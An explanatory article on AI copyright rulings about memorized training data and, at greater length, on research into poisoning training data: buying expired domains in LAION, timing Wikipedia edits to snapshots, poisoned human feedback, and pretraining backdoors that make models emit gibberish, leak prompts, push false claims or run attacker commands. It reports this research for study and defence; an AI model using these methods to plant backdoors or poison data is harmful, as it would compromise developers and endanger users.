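American courts have so far paid more attention to what models output. In 2025, judges ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books could be fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without a licence. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in both cases the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. The Copyright Office wrote in May 2025 that effective safeguards against reproducing protected text count in a developer's favour.

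Under this approach, a patch helps a developer's legal defence even if the memorized text stays in the model, but new attacks could weaken that defence. Liu and colleagues, who include the Columbia copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, compare this with the 2015 Google Books case, in which the court considered how well Google protected its scanned copies. They argue that a developer may have to keep improving its safeguards as extraction methods improve. The price of extraction is one weakness in the argument from lost sales. Extracting the nearly complete Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120, far more than a paperback, though extracting three-quarters of it from Gemini cost under $3.

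GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics, with web search turned off, and received versions close to the originals. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

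OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. It argued that no identifiable part of the model contains a song, that the parameters only reflect what the model learned from all its data, and that nearly all the answers were hallucinations because they differed from the real lyrics. The court held that memorizing a text in a model's parameters is a reproduction, even if nobody can point to where the text is. It reasoned that the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly through the output. According to PwC, the court cited computer-science research showing that models can contain extractable training data, and ruled out coincidence as the explanation for the matching output because the lyrics were too long and complex.

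European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied this exception to assembling a training dataset but not to training the model, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. The amount of damages is a matter for later proceedings, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an English summary.

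LG München I also held the defendants liable for the model's outputs because simple questions had been enough to produce them, but it accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output. The attacker might therefore be responsible for text extracted with a repeated-word attack. OpenAI would still have a problem with the copy inside the model, which on the court's reasoning is itself an infringement and which filtering prompts or answers does not remove.

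The same court applied this reasoning to music in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The judges heard evidence from extraction research and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song in altered, compressed form, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). That article, published in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, is openly hostile to the AI companies.

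The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in November 2025, finding in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. Liu and colleagues think that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed the outcome. In 2023, researchers extracted near-copies of a tiny fraction of Stable Diffusion's training images, but these may not have included any of Getty's. The German ruling against OpenAI is under appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

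## How could an attacker place poisoned data in a web-scale dataset for $60?

In August 2022, an attacker could have rented expired web domains for a year for $60 and controlled what they served. Those domains had hosted about 40,000 of the images in LAION-400M, a popular dataset for training image models. Anyone who downloaded the dataset during that year would have received whatever the attacker put in place of those images. Carlini and colleagues devised this attack and called it split-view poisoning. They also described frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker edits Wikipedia just before its operator saves an official copy.

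Earlier studies found that altering as little as 0.001% of an uncurated dataset could be enough to poison a model, but they assumed the attacker had access to the data. Both attacks gain that access because the people who publish datasets also publish where the data comes from and, in Wikipedia's case, when they will collect it. Without that information, an attacker on the open web would normally have to guess which pages someone was going to collect, and it would seem too late to change a dataset that already exists.

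### Lists of addresses and snapshots

LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, covers five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Publishers of such datasets usually distribute a list of image addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright. A program has usually taken each caption from the web page where the image appeared. One list Carlini showed in the talk includes the captions "a very typical bus station" and "photo of a deer and wildfire". To get the images, a researcher runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever it finds there.

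Other datasets come as snapshots. The publisher saves a copy of the content at a particular time, and everyone downloads that copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots, and so does Common Crawl, an archive that copies billions of web pages roughly once a month.

If a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, an attacker can't change the list but may be able to change the content at those addresses. If it is published as a snapshot, the attacker has to change the content before the publisher saves it. Nobody can alter the saved copy afterward, so any error in it remains.

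Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money or skill and no inside knowledge, who can't rewrite captions or add web addresses to the dataset's list. They also assumed that everyone who maintains or downloads the dataset is honest.

### Buying expired domains

People rent domain names, usually a year at a time. If the owner stops paying, the name eventually goes back on sale, and the next buyer controls every address under it. The dataset's list still contains the old addresses, so anyone who downloads the images later gets whatever the buyer has put there instead of what the list's compilers saw. This is why the attack is called split-view poisoning. The buyer doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because any download during the rental will include the buyer's images.

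Criminals had bought old domains for other purposes, including those of defunct banks and those from which other websites still loaded code. A download program could detect a swapped image by comparing its cryptographic hash with one recorded when the list was made. Of the ten datasets the team studied, only two old collections of faces had such hashes for their images, and most download programs ignored the hashes.

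The attacker can't write the captions but can choose which ones to use. To teach a model that a certain photograph shows an apple, the attacker would look for expired domains that had hosted images with "apple" in their captions, buy the domains, and serve the photograph at those images' addresses.

To measure how much of each dataset was for sale, the team looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a domain seller also listed it in August. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy names to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and worked down the ranking until they reached a budget of $10,000.

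| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
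| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire. But a smaller percentage of a larger dataset can be many more images. The 0.79% of FaceScrub is about 800 images, while the 0.06% of LAION-400M is about 245,000.

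Even a new dataset can contain expired domains. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already control at least 0.15% of its images by buying expired domains for under $10,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the domains they collected first had expired by the time of release.

### What $60 buys

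The $60 is a yearly cost, based on Google Domains prices in August 2022. For that sum, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. In COYO-700M, 0.01% is about 74,700 images, while in PubFig it is only six. The $60 figure applies to all ten datasets in the body of the paper, but the caption of the accompanying chart gives it only as "often" the price.

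The attack is this cheap because a domain's price doesn't depend on how many of a dataset's images it once hosted. An abandoned site with thousands of listed images can cost the same as one with a single image. An attacker would buy the domains with the most images per dollar first, so a larger budget buys far fewer images per dollar. For LAION-400M, a budget of $10,000 is 167 times as large as one of $60, but the team's minimum figure for the number of images it buys is only six times as high.

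### Who was still downloading

Split-view poisoning affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. Most of the datasets were at least a year old, and researchers might have been reusing copies they already had. To find out, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset: the three available domains that had hosted the most images and three others picked at random. Starting in August 2022, they recorded every request to these domains for six months.

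About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six a second. Many came from search engines and other programs that roam the web, so the team needed a way to recognise people who were downloading a dataset. They counted an internet address as a downloader if it passed two tests within some period:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six domains.
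- At least half of its requests to the team's domains were for images in that dataset.

For CC-3M, 2,401 IP addresses requested images in a month, and 64 of them passed both tests. The results table gives a lower figure, at least 29 downloads a month, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Across the ten datasets, the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the first test excluded anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset, which is common with the largest ones. People rarely download all of LAION-2B-en, for example, but they do download smaller collections drawn from it, which could also contain poisoned images.

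The order of the requests is good evidence that these were dataset downloads. The team plotted the requests for Conceptual 12M over time and found that most downloaders worked through the list from the first line to the last. Because the list is in random order, it is hard to think of another reason to request the images in that sequence. Some downloaders finished in a few hours and others took weeks. Also, 77% of all the traffic was labelled as coming from Firefox 72, a browser version that Mozilla had replaced in February 2020. The popular download program img2dataset always uses this label.

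The logs don't record what people did with the images. Some of the 800 downloads may have gone into training commercial models and others into unfinished student projects.

### How the team avoided doing harm

The team never served a poisoned image. Their server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error, which download programs skip, so downloaders got the same result as if the domain were still expired. The team also used a file on the server to ask ordinary web crawlers to stay away. On each domain's home page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody got in touch.

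ETH Zurich's ethics board classed the study as exempt from full review. Google has no such board, but its specialists in ethics, law, privacy and other areas reviewed the plan. The team promised on the home page to delete the logs and let the domains expire when the study ended. Anyone could presumably buy the domains again after that.

Carlini told the audience that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the previous six months had "trusted me not to poison you".

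### Had anyone done this already?

The attack had been possible for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had carried it out. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original CC-3M images, so they could compare them with the current ones. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they compared how similar the pictures looked and found one suspicious domain, where a squatter answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, found the same domain and two others. The original owners of those two had let their registrations lapse and then renewed them, and only the format of the images had changed.

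For LAION-400M, the team no longer had the original images, only numerical summaries of their content. They compared these with two later downloads and found that, of 408 million images, 175 million had changed by April 2022 and 183 million by August. They checked a few thousand of the domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

This makes a large, crude attack on either dataset before late 2022 unlikely, but a small one could have escaped notice. More than four million of LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, and the team investigated only a tiny share of them. Comparing images by similarity can also miss one that an attacker has altered slightly and carefully. The paper reports no such search for the other eight datasets.

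### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker can use frontrunning without owning anything, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Developers have long trained models on Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google. However, volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes.

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which Wikipedia offers because it forbids programs from crawling the live site. Suppose an attacker inserts a false claim at 10:00, Wikipedia saves the article for the snapshot at 10:05, and a volunteer removes the claim at 10:10. The claim stays in that snapshot permanently, and everyone who uses the snapshot gets it, even though it was on the live site for only ten minutes.

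The attacker therefore needs to know when Wikipedia will save a given article. In 2022, the English edition made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, though they are now monthly, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*. Each took nearly a day, so knowing the date wasn't enough. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own block of articles in order of their identification numbers. They ran at much the same speed each time, and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, published the start time of each snapshot as it happened. This gives a simple prediction:

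time the article is saved ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the article was saved last time − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 09:20, a new one that begins at 01:00 should reach it at about 10:20.

Wikimedia doesn't publish when it saved each article for the previous snapshot, so the team worked this out from the public record of edits. The program must have saved an article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. These two edits may be days apart for an article that people seldom edit, but the program saves articles in order, so neighbouring articles help to narrow the gap. Suppose article 500's saved copy includes an edit made at 09:05, and article 510's copy lacks one made at 09:40. The program must have saved article 505 between those two times.

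The team fitted a straight line through these intervals to estimate when the program had saved each article. On average, the estimate could be off by at most 27 minutes. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of the times they later estimated the same way. The predictions tended to be slightly late, because each snapshot ran a little faster than the one before.

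They also needed to know how long a malicious edit survives. They estimated this from edits made between January 2021 and June 2022, because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia and wait, though that would have been the most accurate test. They picked out edits with comments that editors typically leave when they undo a change, assumed that each had undone the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. About half of these reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. An attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot therefore has a reasonable chance of success.

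### The 6.5% estimate

An attacker's edit can fail in two ways. If it comes too late, the program has already saved the article, and if it comes too early, somebody may undo it first. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks in one formula:

A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ (1 − p_rev) · (1 − late)

The sum runs over D, the set of all articles. The attacker edits every article a fixed number of minutes, a, before or after its predicted snapshot time. p_rev is the probability that someone undoes the edit before the program saves the article, and "late" is 1 if the edit misses the snapshot and 0 otherwise. The product of the two brackets is the chance of success for one article, and dividing the sum by the number of articles gives the average.

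The team knew only an interval in which the program had saved each article, so they assumed the worst case for the attacker. An edit counted as late if it came after the start of the interval, and it had to survive until the end. If the interval for an article is 13:45 to 14:40 and the attacker edits the article at 13:30, the edit is in time but has to last 70 minutes. If 30% of malicious edits last that long, the article adds 0.3 to the sum. If the interval had begun at 13:20, the article would have added nothing, even though the program might have saved it at 14:00 with the edit in place.

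They tried many values of a, and the best gave an average of 6.5%. So if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every English Wikipedia article and nobody stopped them, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. That share is 650 times the 0.01% that $60 bought in LAION-400M.

The formula leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its blocking of abusive accounts and internet addresses. Carlini and colleagues say these measures would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They also chose the best value of *a* with hindsight, which an attacker could not do, but they expect that an attacker could estimate it well enough from past snapshots.

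Other simplifications make the figure too low. The formula assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker targeting a few articles could repeat an edit each time someone removed it. The survival times also come only from edits that someone undid, and a plausible false statement might last much longer than ordinary vandalism.

The estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that the timing works than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia someone could poison. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". This wording presents a cautious minimum as a maximum and leaves out the edit limits. The agencies advise anyone using web-scale data to treat both split-view and frontrunning poisoning as viable threats.

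The team did not test the full attack on the live Wikipedia site. They made no edits to it, and they reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

A real attacker might need very few edits. Some systems answer questions from databases built on Wikipedia, and Carlini and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which politicians were gang members. One well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the answer. The false entry could stay in the database for months, because such databases are updated even less often than the snapshots.

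### Wikipedia in other languages

The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these languages, 22 were easier to poison than English.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more vulnerable because their snapshots are easier to predict. Their snapshots finish sooner, so predictions have less time to go wrong, and their speed varies less from one snapshot to the next. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had estimates close to the English one. The very low estimates for some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian, may understate their vulnerability. When people seldom edit an edition, the team can only place each article's saving time within a wide interval, and its worst-case assumptions then rule out most edits.

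Like the English figure, the figures for other languages ignore edit limits and bans. But models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

### Beyond Wikipedia

Current language models are trained on far more text than BERT was, and most of it comes from outside Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. About 97% of its documents come from Common Crawl.

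Carlini and colleagues described a way to poison Common Crawl but didn't try it. An attacker buys an expired domain that Common Crawl has visited before, puts poisoned pages on it and waits for the next visit. Common Crawl has no volunteers to remove the pages, so they can enter every later crawl for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. The pages can also link to other poisoned sites, which the crawler may then discover. The team spent 84 cents searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for suitable domains.

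Common Crawl is so large that poisoning a noticeable share of it is impractical. But developers usually train on selections from it, and a page that is selected makes up a larger share of the selection than of the full crawl. One megabyte of text is 2.5 billionths of a full crawl. In CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, the same megabyte would be 0.0012% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

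Graf and colleagues tried to find out whether pages would get through the selection if an attacker posted poisoned comments on other people's websites. Without posting any comments, they took pages that Common Crawl had saved, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones averaging about 37 words, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
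| Comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| Page survives the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the finished dataset would have to comment on about 190,000 pages. A program could do this, but the estimate is optimistic because it assumes anyone can comment on every page with a comment section. Many sites require an account or delete spam.

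The filters removed more than 90% of the pages whose poisoned comments had survived extraction. They removed almost as many when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, so the filters were rejecting low-quality pages in general rather than detecting the poison. Placing poisoned text in online advertisements failed completely, because the crawler doesn't save the text of the ads.

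## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

Poisoning has worked with as few as 1,000 images in a dataset of 408 million, and with as few as 250 documents among 260 billion tokens of text. Both figures come from tests of narrow effects. Researchers needed far more poisoned data to make a chat model obey harmful requests or to make an AI agent run an attacker's commands, and some of their attempts failed.

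### A thousand images out of 408 million

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attacker who bought expired domains could replace enough images to change a model. Earlier researchers had poisoned models trained on 3 million captioned images, but they assumed the attacker could also write the captions. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger, and an attacker who buys domains can change only the images.

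The team used a common type of model that learns to match pictures with text. It labels a picture by comparing it with each possible label and choosing the best match. The researchers picked ten labels that appeared in the captions of images on expired domains, using only domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They swapped the images only in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on that copy.

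With 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack changed the label of a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, the same number of altered images made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as not safe for work in more than 90% of trials.

The researchers simulated the delivery of the images but actually trained models on them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40 times as many images as these attacks used. But the attacker needs images with suitable captions, which may be on more expensive domains. Each attack targeted a single picture, so the experiment doesn't show what it would take to change how a model treats a whole subject.

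### Poisoned human feedback

An attacker might also poison the data that developers use to tune a chat model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) of ETH Zurich studied the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

In this stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr supposed that one of the raters is an attacker, who adds a secret trigger to harmful prompts and always picks the more harmful answer. The attacker wants the finished model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

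They simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of ratings. The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows the share of test cases in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of ratings poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
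| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A score below 50% means that the reward model usually preferred the harmful answer. Just 212 poisoned conversations (0.5%) were enough to cause this, and a developer who tested the model without the trigger would have noticed nothing.

The chat model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the ratings, or more than 2,000 conversations, an amount that Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. The final training step still uses the attacker's prompts, but the chat model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker influences the chat model only indirectly. Human raters also disagree a lot, and a training method that tolerates their disagreements may also tolerate some poisoned ratings.

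An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. All these figures assume that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer uses the same prompts in both steps.

Rando and Tramèr also trained a chat model for two passes over data that was 3% poisoned. The resulting backdoor was weaker than one from a single pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of examples. This is weak evidence, because the second pass only repeated the same prompts. They would have had to vary the size of the dataset to separate the effect of share from that of number.

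### Four harms planted in pretraining

Outsiders can poison pretraining data more easily than the ratings of a company's answers, because anyone can put text on the web and few outsiders get to rate answers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poison in the pretraining data survives the later stages of training. Two of the eight authors, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, were at ETH. Rando shared first authorship with Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University.

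The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a chat assistant by training it on clean data, first example conversations and then human preferences. They tested four attacks, each on a separate set of models.

| Attack | Intended effect | Needs a trigger | Survived later training |
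|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The model writes gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Belief manipulation | The model favours one product, or a false claim | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No |

Denial of service was the most reliable attack. Some of the poisoned models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger, but otherwise wrote as normally as clean models. In the context extraction test, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack.

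Belief manipulation could reach the most people, because it affects anyone who asks about the topic. The team used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer, and always promoted the wrong answer to the factual ones. After all later training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice on questions they had not seen.

Of the harms tested, only jailbreaking did not survive. The team found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. The poison still had some effect, because the trigger changed the models' answers and often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only about 5% of a full training run, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. They contrast their result with the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety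 training failed to remove backdoors. But Hubinger's team had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, which an outsider normally couldn't do.

The team then repeated the denial-of-service attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, with smaller amounts of poisoned data. The attack clearly persisted at 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. They did not test these lower rates on the other attacks, so the 0.001% figure applies only to denial of service.

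Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, the open model family whose design they followed, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the training data. But the 6.5% estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing, and the same calculation gives only about 0.004% for Dolma 3, where Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of the data.

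### The 250-document result

All the models in that study were trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens. The results are therefore consistent with an attacker needing either a fixed share of the data or a fixed amount. The difference matters a great deal for the largest models, because developers train them on far more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its ties to ETH are slight, since Rando is the only one of the 13 authors who lists the university, and he lists Anthropic too. But he designed and ran the main pretraining experiments, with advice from two colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, who had also moved to Anthropic.

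The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data, and also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

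The backdoor again made the model write gibberish. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 was enough to noticeably degrade the writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed at every size when only 100 were used. According to a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor.

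An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. If an attacker had needed 0.0035% in both cases, the largest model would have required 9.1 million poisoned tokens, or about 5,400 documents. The gap grows with the dataset:

| Training tokens | Documents needed if the share is fixed at 0.0035% | Documents needed if the number is fixed | 250 documents as a share |
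|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | 208,000 | 250 | 0.0000042% |

Under the first rule, training on more data protects a model, because few attackers could place 208,000 documents. Under the second, more data gives no protection and may even help the attacker, since a developer who needs more text has to collect it from more places. The last row extends the rule to a dataset 38 times larger than any the team tested, so it is an illustration of the stakes rather than a prediction.

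The earlier experiments on gibberish are roughly consistent with this threshold. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens (0.001% of their data) but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000.

They also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. At every rate, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in a single training step made each one less effective, possibly because the poison has to be spread over several steps to work. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

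In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned a Llama chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API. So the rule extends beyond gibberish, at least in fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr had leaned towards the opposite conclusion for human feedback, where the attacker can't write the answers that the model learns from.

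### Would 250 documents be enough for something dangerous?

The 250-document attack made models produce gibberish, which does little harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) grants that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but notes that it doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model in the 250-document study was also far smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic itself wrote that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

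In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data and tried to make the finished model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Carlini, Jagielski and Rando, all now at Anthropic, are co-authors, and nobody on the paper lists ETH as an affiliation. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean examples, clean preference data and reinforcement learning on real tasks to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line.

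With 0.1% poisoned data, the backdoor survived all of this. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text that a user might type anyway, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the agent issued the command in 1.8% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

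The results with fewer documents were much weaker. The table shows the share of prompts on which the rare-string attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, after all training. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash means the team reported no run.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
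| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary-looking trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes, and 2,500 failed at the two sizes where the team tried them.

This wasn't a direct test of the 250-document result, though it looks like a failure to replicate it. Hu and colleagues tested a different behaviour and measured it after several further stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs straight after pretraining. The documents were also much shorter. Judging by the poisoning rates, they averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in the earlier study. Matching that amount would take about 2,100 documents of this length, and the attack barely worked with 2,500.

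The bottom row of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in one model and 0.8% in a larger one that had seen more clean text. But single runs are noisy. When the team trained the largest model three times at the full 0.1%, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The evidence suggests that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a small model, but that a dangerous backdoor that survives further training takes many more. Nobody has yet shown how many more, or whether that number stays constant as models grow.

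### When clean data helps the attacker

Under both rules, clean data either dilutes the poison or makes no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data makes the poison stronger.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it still answered in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never for other names. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no ordinary ones produced at most 4% German answers.

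Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. If every training example contains the trigger, the data don't separate the trigger from the task, and the model tends to associate the hidden trait with the task. Clean examples of the same task contain neither the trigger nor the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger.

Adding clean data also strengthened the effect of poisoned data in a small image classifier. After training with 500 mislabelled digits that carried a white patch, the classifier made the intended mistake on 9.8% of other patched digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In a test more relevant to AI safety, the poisoned examples showed cheating on tasks and included an instruction that invited it. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

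These results count against measuring danger by percentage, since a dataset that was 100% poison did less damage than one that was 30% poison. They also complicate the rule based on the number of poisoned examples, because the same 5,000 examples had no effect in one dataset and a large effect in another. Clarke and colleagues still found that an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. All their language-model experiments used fine-tuning. Pretraining data always includes plenty of clean text, so these results probably change little there. They matter more for a developer who checks a suspicious batch by training on it alone, because the batch may look harmless.

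### Getting selected, and surviving later training

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem is getting any page selected for the training data, not the number of documents. Filters like those that Graf and colleagues tested reject most pages, and an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make that page longer.

The gibberish attack needs the fewest documents, but it may also be among the easiest to remove. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for unpredictable text might catch gibberish, while biased product comparisons read like ordinary English and would probably pass. Developers sometimes have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

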